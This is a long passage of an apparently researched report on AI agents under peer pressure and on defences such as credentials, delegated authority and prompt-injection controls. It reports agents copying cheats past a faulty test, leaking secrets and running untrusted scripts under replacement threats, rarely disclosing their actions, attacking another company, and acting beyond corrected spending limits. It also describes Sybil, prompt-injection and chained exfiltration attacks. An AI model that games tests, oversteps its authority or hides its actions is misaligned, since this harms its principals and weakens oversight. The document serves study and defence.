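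In more than 400 violations that followed a reversal, the agent never named a teammate as a reason, and in about 90% of them it gave no explanation. An investigator who read only the agent's own log would not see what came before the violation. They would also need the messages the agent had received, in order.

The teammates were scripted, but in a follow-up, messages from agents that had really broken the rule were just as influential. The test's narrow scope is a bigger limitation. @IT's *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた* points out that Check Point used one model in one controlled scenario. Undecided agents are also the easiest to sway, so the 98% violation rate is a poor guide to how an agent would behave if it firmly supported the rule from the start.

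### Examples that paid off

A larger study found that colleagues' example strongly influenced agents, with no reversal. According to Newsroom America's *When AI agents learn to cheat from their colleagues* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran 17 experiments in which coding agents on six models made 20,111 submissions. The exercises included a faulty automated test, which Vaid's instructions allowed the agents to report but not to bypass. In one team experiment, 94% of the agents that saw a colleague's accepted shortcut broke the rule, compared with 4% of those whose shared records held only legitimate work.

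Vaid's agents could see that the shortcut had worked, whereas Check Point's agent had only its teammates' word that they had opened the file. An accepted shortcut shows an agent both how to cheat and that the grading system lets cheats through. EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* (2026) reports that the behaviour carried over to new problems, so the agents were not just pasting in a ready-made answer. In a separate experiment, 59 of 172 agents (34%) broke the rule even though a reviewing AI rejected almost every improper solution.

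Models differed here too. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut. In networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds after Vaid planted one violation. The effect might not weaken in larger groups. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* quotes the researcher De Marzo as saying the strongest models stay coordinated in groups of more than a thousand, while informal human groups typically break apart at a few hundred.

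Emergence AI ran agents in five simulated worlds. Security Boulevard's *Researchers left AI agents alone in a virtual town* (2026) reports that Claude agents stayed peaceful when they lived only with other Claude agents, but took up intimidation and theft when they lived among other models. Emergence calls this "normative drift". The Claude agents may have imitated their neighbours, or they may have started stealing to keep up with neighbours who stole from them.

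The best record outside deliberate experiments on conformity comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. The attack targeted another organisation, but any peer influence was between OpenAI's own agents. The agents' stated reason doesn't prove that their peers' conduct caused the decision, just as the silence of Check Point's agent doesn't prove that its peers had no effect.

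### A crowd that charges for help

TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes a test in which the company AE Studio gave coding agents on nine models a broken pricing service to repair and a secret token to guard. A forum of 24 other agents had the solution, but an agent had to hand over the token and run an untrusted installation script to get it. In 181 trials, the agents gave up the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. On an ordinary help forum, the rates were 2% and 0%.

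This seems to conflict with Check Point's finding that urging backfires, largely because the two experiments had different baselines. With no urging, a third of Check Point's runs ended in a violation, whereas AE Studio's agents hardly ever posted a secret on an ordinary forum. The rates under pressure were close. Check Point's agent broke its rule in 9% to 17% of runs when teammates pressed it to, and AE Studio's agents leaked the token in 15%.

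The groups also offered different things. Check Point's agent could already reach the file, so its teammates had nothing to offer it in exchange, and a favour already received gave it no reason to expect another. AE Studio's agents were stuck, and the forum had the fix. An agent can reject a bad argument by finding its flaw, but the only thing wrong with a real offer of help may be what is asked in return, which the agent has to weigh against failing at its task.

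The choice of model probably also explains part of the contrast. HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* reports that most of the leaked secrets came from DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, both cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request from the forum in 50 trials. Providers' content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so neither has a full score. An average over such different models describes none of them well. Check Point tested only one model, which may have been one of the more resistant ones.

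AE Studio's comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of agents. A single agent that held the fix and asked for the same thing in return might have collected just as many tokens. To measure that effect, researchers would have to keep the offer fixed and vary the number of agents backing it.

Some of the pressure came from the agents' own side. When the researchers told agents that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of agents that had no such warning. A company that threatens its agent to get better work may therefore make the agent more willing to accept a stranger's terms. In 49 runs with no mention of the forum, 80% of the agents still found and opened it and 59% signed up, though only three posted the token and five ran the script.

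The agents rarely volunteered what they had done but mostly admitted it when asked. Of the 43 that gave up the token, eight told their users unprompted and all 43 confirmed it when asked. Of the 117 in the script case, 15 told their users unprompted and 109 confirmed it when asked. Those totals are too large for the 181 trials alone, so they must include other runs. Asking an agent what it did may work better than relying on it to explain why, since Check Point's agent left its peers out of every explanation.

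A peer's urging may also work better when other evidence supports it. Researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi, McGill and other institutions built 16 workplace settings and ran 210 tasks in each, using six models, according to Seoul Shinmun's *“승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개* (2026). They varied whether a peer advised skipping a safety procedure, whether the agent's memory contained past exceptions, and whether a superior ordered it to act now and get approval later. With none of these, agents disclosed confidential information without permission in 16.5% of cases. Combining two of them raised the rate to 60.1%, but combining all three raised it only to 50.3%.

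Those rates don't show how much the peer contributed. They are still a reason not to be too reassured by Check Point's obedient agent, because a real agent may find an old exception in its memory that seems to prove its colleague right. The rate may have dropped with all three because so much pressure at once looked suspicious, though the figures don't establish that.

### One party under many names

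An agent that seeks a second opinion can end up asking the same party twice. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent participants. John Douceur named the problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which was about networks of strangers' computers. Someone who stores copies of a file on five machines for safety gains little if one person secretly runs all five. Douceur argued that, without a central authority to certify identities, an attacker can practically always present more than one identity. Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve this. If a network admits anyone three members vouch for, an attacker who controls three members can admit as many more as it likes.

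Agents make the attack easier, because each false participant can hold a conversation in its own style. The number of accounts is therefore a poor guide to how many people are behind them. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) mentions an early social network for agents that attracted tens of thousands of them within days and quickly filled with spam and scams.

A small calculation shows how a purchasing agent should treat endorsements from accounts it can't trace. Suppose that one new supplier in 20 is a fraud that writes all its own endorsements. The other 19 are honest, and each of their customers independently endorses them 80% of the time. If the purchasing agent finds *n* accounts and every one endorses the supplier, the chance that the supplier is a fraud is

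0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8ⁿ)

The chance of fraud is about 9% with three endorsements, 33% with ten and 82% with twenty. Honest suppliers almost never please twenty customers in a row, so the purchasing agent should grow more suspicious as unanimous praise accumulates. A careful fraudster would make some of its accounts complain. If each account complained at random a fifth of the time, the reviews would look like an honest supplier's, and the chance of fraud would stay at 5% however many reviews there were.

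The peers applying the pressure need not exist. *Frontier models cave to peer pressure*, a forum post, summarises a paper from Waterloo with 22,500 trials in which researchers told a model that other named models had already agreed on an answer, which was wrong. No other model was running. The tested model would work out the right answer in its notes and then submit the wrong one, and two invented peers were enough to cause this. The post is a secondhand account, but the experiment's design rules out the possibility that the model was responding to good evidence from its peers.

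### A live network of a hundred agents

Microsoft Research carried out a Sybil attack on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents acted for different people. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. They posted in forums, exchanged private messages, traded goods and voted on one another's posts. Most had weeks of history when the tests began, and a timer activated each one every few minutes, so they acted without waiting for their owners.

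The attacker registered three accounts with official-sounding names, using only the normal sign-up process. Each account contacted a target about the same invented audit and named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it. Many agents complied. One received messages from all three accounts within eight seconds and replied with the names of five real contacts, a summary of each conversation, timestamps and message counts. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions.

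The targets tried to be careful by seeking confirmation, but the attacker had chosen whom they would ask. Some agents on the platform recognised the problem, and one replied that "a chorus is not a credential." A purchasing agent could avoid it by seeking confirmation only from parties it knew before the request arrived.

A second attack used real agents instead of invented ones. The attacker manipulated one agent into posting a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to comment and vote for the post. 42 agents wrote 299 comments, including 108 by the agent that made the post. Other agents made up supporting details. One that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted, so nothing in the activity led back to the attacker.

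Most of the agents in that thread's crowd were who they claimed to be, and many had different owners, so an identity check would have found little wrong. But they supplied almost no independent evidence, because they were all reacting to one false post and to each other. A purchasing agent that counted only endorsements from separately owned accounts would resist the three false auditors but not this crowd.

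The other two attacks passed through chains of agents. In one, a single message asked an agent to send its owner's private wallet data to the attacker, then forward the request to another agent. All six agents in the test complied. The message returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The attack used over 100 model calls, which the platform charged to the victims' owners. This result is more worrying than the earlier illustration, in which an 80% chance at each handover made a long unbroken chain unlikely. However, one run with six agents can't establish a rate.

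In the other, the attacker asked one agent to befriend a second and report back on its setup. The first agent wrote its own, friendlier version of the request instead of forwarding it, and over five messages the second agent disclosed its owner's medical schedule, pharmacy, disability accommodation and emergency contact. The rewriting made the request more believable and removed every trace of the attacker, much as the purchasing agent's summary hid where the new bank account came from.

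Microsoft's case studies show that each of these attacks can work among agents with real histories, but Microsoft gives no overall success rates.

### How far the findings reach across a boundary

Microsoft's study came closest to dealings between organisations, because its agents acted for different people with separate private data. But one company ran the platform and could inspect or stop what happened on it, which Reid and colleagues would call singular governance. AE Studio's forum represented a group of outsiders, although one team controlled both sides. Check Point, Vaid and the workplace study all tested agents working as colleagues. None of the experiments measured what happens when agents from several real companies pressure another company's agent.

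Some of the effects should be weaker when the agents belong to different organisations. Check Point's teammates had accepted the same rule as the tested agent, so their change of mind could be evidence that the rule had changed. But if three other manufacturers' agents share their sales forecasts with the bearing supplier, the purchasing agent learns nothing about whether its own finance department would allow it to do the same. A company could train or instruct its agent to avoid the mistake of inferring its own permissions from what outsiders do.

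False confirmation will probably become more dangerous when agents belong to different organisations, because it is harder to detect. Inside a company, an administrator can look up who created three accounts that all confirm the same claim. On an open marketplace, a purchasing agent may have no way to find out, and no single participant sees enough of the traffic to notice that the accounts always act together.

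### Defences that arose among the agents

Some of Microsoft's agents began to resist attacks without being specifically told to. One repeatedly warned others about suspicious content, although it had only a general standing instruction to protect its owner's private data. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the platform's top posts. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before, and newcomers picked up the same habits before facing an attack. Vaid's networks of coding agents offer some support from a controlled setting, since warnings from agents that obeyed the rules limited the spread of cheating.

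Microsoft Research describes these as early signs, and only a few agents started the change. Depending on it would also be risky, because the false accusation on the same platform was a security warning too. The agents that adopted the manifesto and those that joined the pile-on were both responding to a popular post about a threat.

However, the manifesto encouraged agents to withhold private data, which usually does little harm if the threat turns out to be imaginary, while the accusation led them to act against somebody else. An agent could therefore let a crowd make it more cautious with its principal's data and money, but require better evidence before becoming less cautious or acting against a third party. Even then, a purchasing agent that grows more cautious whenever it hears a warning may cancel a legitimate order if a rival's agents spread a rumour about the bearing supplier.

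## Proving who an agent is and what it may do

Before the bearing supplier ships an order, it needs to know that the manufacturer's purchasing agent sent it, that the agent works for the manufacturer, and that the manufacturer allowed it to spend the money. The supplier can't inspect the agent, so it needs evidence it can check from outside. Cryptography can provide good evidence on all three points, but none on whether the agent is honest or whether somebody persuaded it to place the order.

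### Signatures, credentials and the check itself

A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If somebody alters the message after it is signed, the check fails. A credential is a signed statement by one party, the issuer, about another. For example, the manufacturer might sign a statement that a certain public key belongs to its purchasing agent. Someone who copies this credential can't use it without the agent's secret key, because the supplier can ask the agent to sign a fresh random number.

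South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build on two standards that already handle logins across the web. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one online service limited access to another, as when a calendar application reads flight bookings. OpenID Connect adds evidence of who the user is. In the pump example, their scheme would work like this:

1. A purchasing manager logs in to an identity provider, the service that vouches for her account. The provider issues a token, a small signed file, that identifies her.
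2. She registers the purchasing agent with the provider. A second token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It lists what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether she has withdrawn it.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the supplier. The supplier's software checks the signatures, asks the provider whether the tokens are still valid, and compares the order with the limits.
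5. Both companies log the exchange, so an investigator can later trace the order to the manager.

Ordinary software, not a language model, should carry out the fourth step. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had identified relying on a model alone for security procedures as a weakness. A model that reads "credential verified" in a message may treat the claim as true, but no argument can change the result of a signature check.

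The limits must also be written so that software can enforce them. South and colleagues consider plain-language rules too imprecise to rely on alone, since two systems may disagree about what counts as "sensitive data". They suggest having a model translate the manager's instructions into exact rules, which she then reviews. Her review is a weak point, because long rules are hard to read and people who get frequent approval requests start granting them without reading them.

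It is not obvious what an agent's identity should refer to. The manufacturer may run many copies of its purchasing agent, and one of them may have read a malicious price list that the others never saw. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes an ID for each instance, roughly one user's session with a system. The paper compares this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one plane and leads to its maintenance history. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge one in somebody else's name, or attach a real ID to a different agent. Encryption and signatures deal with the first two attacks, but preventing the third requires a secure link between the ID and what the agent it identifies sends.

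### Authority that can only narrow

Suppose the manufacturer needs a scarce type of bearing, and its purchasing agent asks an agent at an outside parts broker to find some. The broker's agent finds them and asks a payment company's agent to settle the invoice. With each request, one agent passes part of its authority to the next.

| Who grants authority to whom | Purpose | Limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
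| Manufacturer to purchasing agent | Goods from approved suppliers | €20,000 | End of the month |
| Purchasing agent to broker's agent | One type of bearing | €5,000 | In three days |
| Broker's agent to payment agent | One invoice from one approved supplier | €4,200 | Tonight |

The payment agent may do only what every grant in the chain allows. In mathematical terms, its effective grant is the intersection of all three:

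*G* = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂ ∩ *G*₃

The intersection is the smallest limit for amounts, the earliest expiry for time, and the entries that appear on every list for goods or suppliers. If the broker's agent had written €8,000 in its grant, the payment agent's limit would have been €5,000, because the broker's agent had no authority to grant more. Each agent signs its grant together with a reference to the previous one, so the payment agent's software can verify all the grants without relying on the broker's honesty.

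The rule also addresses the confused deputy problem. The payment company can move a lot of money for its other customers, but here its agent uses only the authority that came with the request.

Narrowing doesn't ensure that a grant is sensible. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that cryptography can stop a later grant from exceeding an earlier one, but the choice of scope may still depend on a model. A purchasing agent that the broker has persuaded could grant the full €20,000.

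Intersection also doesn't limit the total. The broker's agent could give five payment agents €5,000 each, and together they could spend €25,000 even though every chain was valid. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that prevents this by reserving money against both a limit per transaction and a total limit before it issues a single-use credential. With a total limit of €5,000 and €4,200 already reserved, a second request for €1,000 would fail. The protocol makes each reservation in one indivisible step, so two agents can't claim the same money. The drawback is that somebody has to keep the running total, and every agent that spends from it has to be able to reach it.

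Limits can also change meaning between organisations that label their data and permissions differently. South and colleagues give the example of a project-management agent that asks an accounting agent for figures and describes what it is allowed to see. The accounting agent replies with a precise version of that description, such as read-only access to one year's transactions, showing only totals and vendors' names. The user or the first agent approves this version, and the system logs it. But the accounting agent's organisation still has to enforce the limit, and the user can't make it do so.

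### Carrying authority across the boundary

*A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) sets out requirements for passing identity and authority from one organisation to another. Like Mohiuddin's draft on protocol pivoting, this March 2026 Internet-Draft is a work in progress rather than a standard, and it was due to expire on 16 September 2026. It leaves some important matters to a later version, including exactly how to represent a chain of delegations.

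The draft puts a gateway at the boundary. The purchasing agent gives the gateway its token and states its purpose. If company policy allows the request, the gateway has an authorisation server swap the token for a narrower one that the supplier accepts. The agent sends the new token with its order, along with a signed record of the chain that led to it. The gateway and the supplier check that nobody has withdrawn the authority, and both sides' systems log what happened.

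King and colleagues require the agent's identity and its principal's identity to appear separately in the record. The supplier can then tell whether the agent is placing an order for the purchasing department or for somebody else. The record must also include every agent in between and how much further each may delegate.

A delegation record would not have stopped the false bank account number in the earlier payment example, because the attacker's number arrived in a task that the purchasing agent had authority to send. The record shows who authorised a task but not who supplied the facts in it, so companies have to track the source of important facts separately.

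### Payment mandates

Agent payments have moved from proposals into use. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google introduced with PayPal and others, uses a signed record called a mandate. A mandate can include a spending cap, a summary of the basket and whether a person was present (Hu and Rong, 2025, *Inter-Agent Trust Models*). *Provable Authority* explains that the protocol ties each mandate to its transaction with a hash, a short code computed from the contents. If the seller changes the price, the hash changes and the mandate no longer matches.

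A dishonest or faulty system might still present the same mandate twice. Researchers have proposed an extension to the protocol that prevents a mandate from being used more than once, even when several requests arrive together.

Visa has a protocol for identifying agents to merchants, and OpenAI and Stripe have one for checkout. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched its Agent Pay service in Australia in January 2026 for some customers of two banks. The merchant, its bank and the cardholder's bank can see that an agent, rather than the cardholder, made the purchase, which should help in a dispute about who bought what.

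Unlike a signed Agent Card, a mandate authorises a particular purchase, but Hu and Rong caution that it is evidence of permission, not of sound reasoning. If a sales agent invents a deadline and the purchasing agent hurries to buy, the mandate for that purchase is still valid.

### A limit that changed during a negotiation

Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorised its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Technical problems stretched the negotiation over several days, during which the company realised the limit should have been $10,000 and corrected it in its permission system. The agent had checked its authority only once, at the start, and closed a deal above the new limit. Because the seller was another organisation, the company's practical recourse was the marketplace's dispute process.

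The agent in this case had permission when it started, and nobody forged anything, but it relied on an old copy of a limit that had since changed. The simplest fix is to check the limit again immediately before committing.

Grants that expire quickly also help. A manager who withdraws a grant waits at most its full duration for it to lapse, and half that on average if she withdraws it at a random moment. The average wait is three and a half days for a one-week grant and 30 minutes for a one-hour grant. With one-hour grants, the agent would have had to renew its authority many times during the negotiation, and would have received the $10,000 limit well before the deal closed. King and colleagues recommend that access tokens last minutes to hours, and that the credentials identifying an agent last hours or days.

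Credentials that expire quickly need constant renewal, and Reid and colleagues consider them a poor fit for long-running agents. They also see no reliable way to tell everyone who might rely on a credential that it has been withdrawn, unless a central provider stays in touch with all of them.

Live checks have gaps as well. King and colleagues allow a recipient to reuse an earlier answer about a credential's status for a few minutes in sensitive settings, or about an hour where the risk is lower. If the status service is unreachable, the recipient can refuse the request, or accept it and verify later. Refusal is safer for a large order that the buyer can't reverse, but it lets anyone who can disable the status service stop the manufacturer from buying.

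The seller should check too, since a buyer's agent that has missed one change may miss others. *Provable Authority* calls for a fresh check against the company record that also sets employees' limits, each time a party relies on an agent's authority. But a seller has little reason to look for grounds to refuse a sale, so a marketplace might have to make the check compulsory.

Withdrawing authority from one agent should also cancel whatever authority that agent passed on, but this is harder when several departments use the same outside agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authority remains valid. If the manufacturer's maintenance department had also hired the broker's agent, cancelling the purchasing agent's grant would not affect that second arrangement. This avoids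 interrupting legitimate work, but a manager who wants to shut the broker out completely has to find every chain.

### Six bases of trust

A company might want to know more about a counterparty than its identity and permissions. Hu and Rong compare six possible bases for one agent's trust in another. They use "brief" to mean a claim that somebody else has endorsed.

| Basis | What it rests on | What it establishes | How it fails |
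|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | A credential from an issuer | An identity, role or qualification that the issuer vouches for | The issuer is careless or corrupt, or withdraws the credential too late |
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | What the agent says it offers | The description is false |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence | That a specified action or calculation took place | The specification omits what matters, or the action itself is harmful |
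| Stake | A deposit that the agent can lose | That detected cheating has a price | Cheating pays more than the deposit, or nobody detects it |
| Reputation | Ratings and past dealings | How the agent treated others | Ratings are fake, or the agent's behaviour changes |
| Constraint | Technical limits on the agent | The most damage it can do | The limits are too loose, or the agent gets around them |

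The supplier's Agent Card is a claim even when the supplier has signed it, because the signature protects the wording from changes but doesn't make it true. A certificate from an independent testing laboratory would be a brief. Proof can go further, as when an agent uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing the data. But no calculation can show that the bearings are in the warehouse or that they will last, so proof is much more useful for digital work than for physical goods.

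Unlike the others, constraint doesn't depend on judging the counterparty correctly. A €5,000 limit on the broker's agent caps the loss whether or not that agent is honest.

Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough and that the evidence required should increase with the possible harm. An agent looking up public information could rely on claims and credentials. A small, reversible payment would also need a signed instruction and perhaps a small deposit. Large transactions would need cryptographic proof, narrow permissions and a deposit matched to the worst plausible loss. In life-critical uses, a person would have to approve the action. This is sensible, but Hu and Rong based it on a comparison of designs and didn't measure how much loss each combination prevents.

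### What a reputation is worth

Reputation is the basis for trust that people know best from online shopping. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes reputation, which is an agent's public record, from trust, which is the private threshold a principal sets for a particular task. An agent with an excellent record may still fall short of the threshold for a dangerous job.

It also warns that an agent can inflate its record by accepting only easy work. In an invented example, agent A succeeds at 99% of easy jobs and 60% of hard ones, while agent B is better at both, with 100% and 85%. If A takes 95 easy jobs and five hard ones, and B takes 20 easy jobs and 80 hard ones, A succeeds at about 97 out of 100 and B at 88. A buyer who used the overall score to choose an agent for a hard job would pick A and face a 40% risk of failure instead of 15%. Scoring each kind of job separately would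 prevent this mistake, but it takes longer to collect enough ratings for each.

A public reputation system for agents already exists. In *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed adding three public registers to A2A, stored on a blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls. One register holds identities, one holds feedback, and one holds the results of independent checks on agents' work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that a web certificate authenticates a domain name but gives no information about its owner's conduct. The feedback register is meant to fill that gap.

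The registers went live on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, on 29 January 2026. OB-David studied their data up to 9 June in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* and found that more active agents tended to have better reputations, even after adjustments. OB-David does not treat this link as strictly causal. Good agents may attract more business, or agents may get favourable ratings just from being busy. Ratings would help a buyer choose only in the first case.

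Reid and colleagues set two conditions for a reliable reputation system. It must make new identities hard to obtain, so that agents can't use them to escape bad ratings or write their own good ones. It must also encourage complaints, because language models tend to overweight praise when they combine reports about others. They found no system in use that met either condition. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could confirm only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

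Even honest ratings can go out of date, since a supplier may replace the agent that earned them. Hu and Rong recommend putting an agent on probation when its model or owner changes. This requires the buyer to know about the change. The instance IDs that Chan and colleagues propose could help by including the version of the system in use.

Given these weaknesses, reputation is best used in the modest way Hu and Rong suggest. A good score can move a supplier up the list or reduce how often the manufacturer runs extra checks, but it should never replace a basic safeguard, because an agent can build a good record in order to betray the trust it earns.

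### A properly identified agent can still lie

The main objection to checking agents' identity and authority is that these checks don't address most of the harm that persuasive or deceptive agents cause. The checks would all pass if the supplier's real sales agent used a valid key to sign a false statement about its stock. They would also pass if that agent talked the manufacturer's purchasing agent, which is authorised to spend €20,000, into spending €19,000 on the wrong bearings.

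But identity makes penalties and limits possible. A marketplace can't ban a seller that returns the next day under another name, and a buyer can't claim compensation from a company it can't find. In the earlier calculation of when cheating pays, the chance to start again under a new name nearly doubled the value of the dishonest seller's plan. A cap of €5,000 per supplier also means little if one supplier can appear as ten. Chan and colleagues make a similar case with serial numbers, which let a manufacturer recall a faulty product and help to establish who is liable.

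The reply works only if somebody can discover the lie and reach the liar, and discovery isn't always possible. A company set up for a single fraud can hold a valid credential and have nothing left for a court to take. If the counterparty persuades the purchasing agent with a true but one-sided argument, there may be nobody to punish. In such cases, limiting what the purchasing agent is authorised to do protects the manufacturer better than verifying that authorisation thoroughly.

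### The privacy cost and the missing issuer

An identity system can reveal a lot about the companies that use it. In the scheme from South and colleagues, the identity provider handles each login, so it could work out which services an agent uses. A list of the suppliers a manufacturer's agent has contacted might give away a new product. South and colleagues suggest giving the agent a different pseudonym for each service, or using credentials that the agent presents directly to the service and that disclose only what the service needs.

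A reputation system requires suppliers to combine their records of an agent's behaviour, which they can't do if the purchasing agent uses a different pseudonym with each of them. A trusted party could link the pseudonyms after a serious complaint, but it would then hold the information that they were meant to hide.

Proof of authority can also weaken a buyer's bargaining position. If the purchasing agent shows the supplier a credential with a €20,000 limit, the sales agent can aim its price at that figure, as sellers did in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. The supplier only needs to know whether the final price is within the limit. Reid and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that can confirm facts like this, for example that a buyer has enough money, without revealing the balance.

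How much an ID should disclose remains unsettled. Chan and colleagues would show some details, such as the user's identity, only to certain parties, but admit it is hard to stop those parties from passing them on. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists as open questions when an ID should lead to the user, and how to stop attackers from using IDs to single out particular agents. For now, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, mostly where agents can do a lot of harm, such as in financial transactions. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps at a slower rate.

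Somebody also has to issue credentials that strangers will accept. According to Reid and colleagues, the technical standards are mature, but no widely trusted issuer exists for agents. Commercial platforms can vouch for agents that run on their own systems, but people who run agents on their own machines have no equivalent. The closest precedent is Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that issues certificates to websites and helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. Nobody has both the funding and the standing to do the same for agents.

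The precedent covers only part of the problem, because an automated service can test whether an applicant controls a web address but not whether the manufacturer's finance department approved a €20,000 limit. Only the manufacturer can confirm that. An outside issuer must link the manufacturer's public key to the real company, and the manufacturer can then sign its own agents' permissions.

Two companies with a standing contract can manage without an outside issuer by exchanging keys when they sign it. The lack of an issuer matters most when the purchasing agent finds a new supplier on the open web and has no good way to find out who holds the supplier's key.

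## Limiting what a persuaded agent can do

Since credentials can't stop a supplier's agent from talking the purchasing agent into a bad deal, the manufacturer should assume that some attempts will succeed. It can limit the damage with ordinary software outside the model, where arguments have no effect.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which attackers tried to inject instructions into coding agents running on Claude Opus 4.5, a fairly resistant model. The attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Newer models may resist better, but an agent that deals with the same supplier every day gives an attacker many attempts.

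### What tight limits cost

Limits strict enough to stop every attack could remove the reason for using an agent. If the purchasing agent may only reorder listed parts at listed prices, a simple reordering program would do the same job more cheaply. The manufacturer pays for a language model to handle discontinued parts, late deliveries and unexpected offers, all of which require the agent to act on something an outsider wrote.

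The best evidence for this objection comes from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which argues that earlier tests understated how much defences interfere with legitimate work. In AgentDojo, a widely used set of tasks for testing prompt injection, only 6 of 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after it starts, so a defence can score well by making the agent stick to its first plan. Earlier tests also contained few helpful instructions from third parties, such as a login prompt on a checkout page, so a defence lost little by ignoring them all. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that each require replanning and include at least one such instruction, then combined them with attacks to make 560 test cases. Almost all of the ten defences they tested either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work.

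The objection holds for uniform limits, but a company can set a different limit for each action. Blocking changes to bank accounts, for example, does little harm because the purchasing agent hardly ever needs to make them. Limits are hardest to set for actions that are useful every day and expensive when they go wrong, above all placing orders.

### Three messages and eight controls

Suppose the purchasing agent receives three messages from the bearing supplier. The first is a price list with a hidden command to email the manufacturer's sales forecast to an outside address. The second is an invoice with a false claim that the supplier has changed banks. In the third, the sales agent truthfully says that the unit price is lower for 5,000 bearings than for 1,000, but omits that the supplier is about to discontinue that bearing. The table shows what each control would do if it worked as designed.

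| Control | Hidden command to send the forecast | False new bank account | One-sided case for 5,000 bearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed message format | Stops it | Stops it if the format has no field for accounts | Removes the sales talk but not the offer |
| Reading model with no tools | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Provenance labels | Stop it | Stop it if payments require an account from finance's records | No effect |
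| Separate session for each supplier | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Trust zones | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Caps on spending and data | Stop it if the agent can't open the forecast | Limit the loss | Limit the loss |
| Confirmation through a second channel | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
| Delay and human approval | Stop it if the reviewer notices | Stop it if the reviewer notices | Stop it if the reviewer notices |

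### Fixed formats and readers without tools

A fixed message format removes the free text that an outside agent could use to command or pressure an assistant. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, built one for assistants that plan travel, look for homes or buy insurance. A language model first converts the outside agent's message into fields such as destination, star rating and price per night. An ordinary program then checks each field against a list of allowed values or a type, such as a date or a number, and discards everything else, even if an attacker fools the model. Hotel names can't all be listed in advance, so the program replaces each one with a code such as "hotel_3", which stops a command disguised as a name from reaching the assistant.

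In the pump example, the supplier's messages would arrive as part numbers, quantities, prices and dates, with no field that could hold the hidden command. The purchasing agent doesn't need a field for bank accounts, because finance keeps those. But the program can't check whether a correctly formatted price is true. Abdelnabi and colleagues add that a false offer may become harder to doubt without the pushy language that might have raised suspicion.

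A format also works only for subjects where someone can list the necessary terms in advance. If the supplier wants to warn that a bearing can't take the pump's speed and the format has no field for that, the format blocks the warning as well as the sales talk.

When an agent has to read free text, a company can divide the work between two models, as the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The planner receives only the principal's request and decides which tools to use. The reader processes the outside text but has no tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system in which the planner writes its plan as a short program before either model reads any outside text. The program might collect quotes from three suppliers, have the reader extract the price from each, and order from the cheapest supplier. A command hidden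 in a quote could corrupt the price the reader extracts, but it couldn't add a step that sends an email.

This separation does not prevent payment to the false bank account. If the plan is to pay the account on the invoice, the reader extracts the attacker's account number and the program pays it.

### Labels that stay with the data

CaMeL therefore also labels each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the label records where the value came from and who may read it, and a program checks this against the company's rules before every tool call. The manufacturer could allow payments only to account numbers from finance's own records. The number on the invoice carries the supplier's label, so the program blocks the payment however convincing the message was. This works even though the agent can't tell whether the account really belongs to the supplier, because the rule depends only on where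 the number came from. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of an attacker altering a recipient's address, which the same kind of check can catch.

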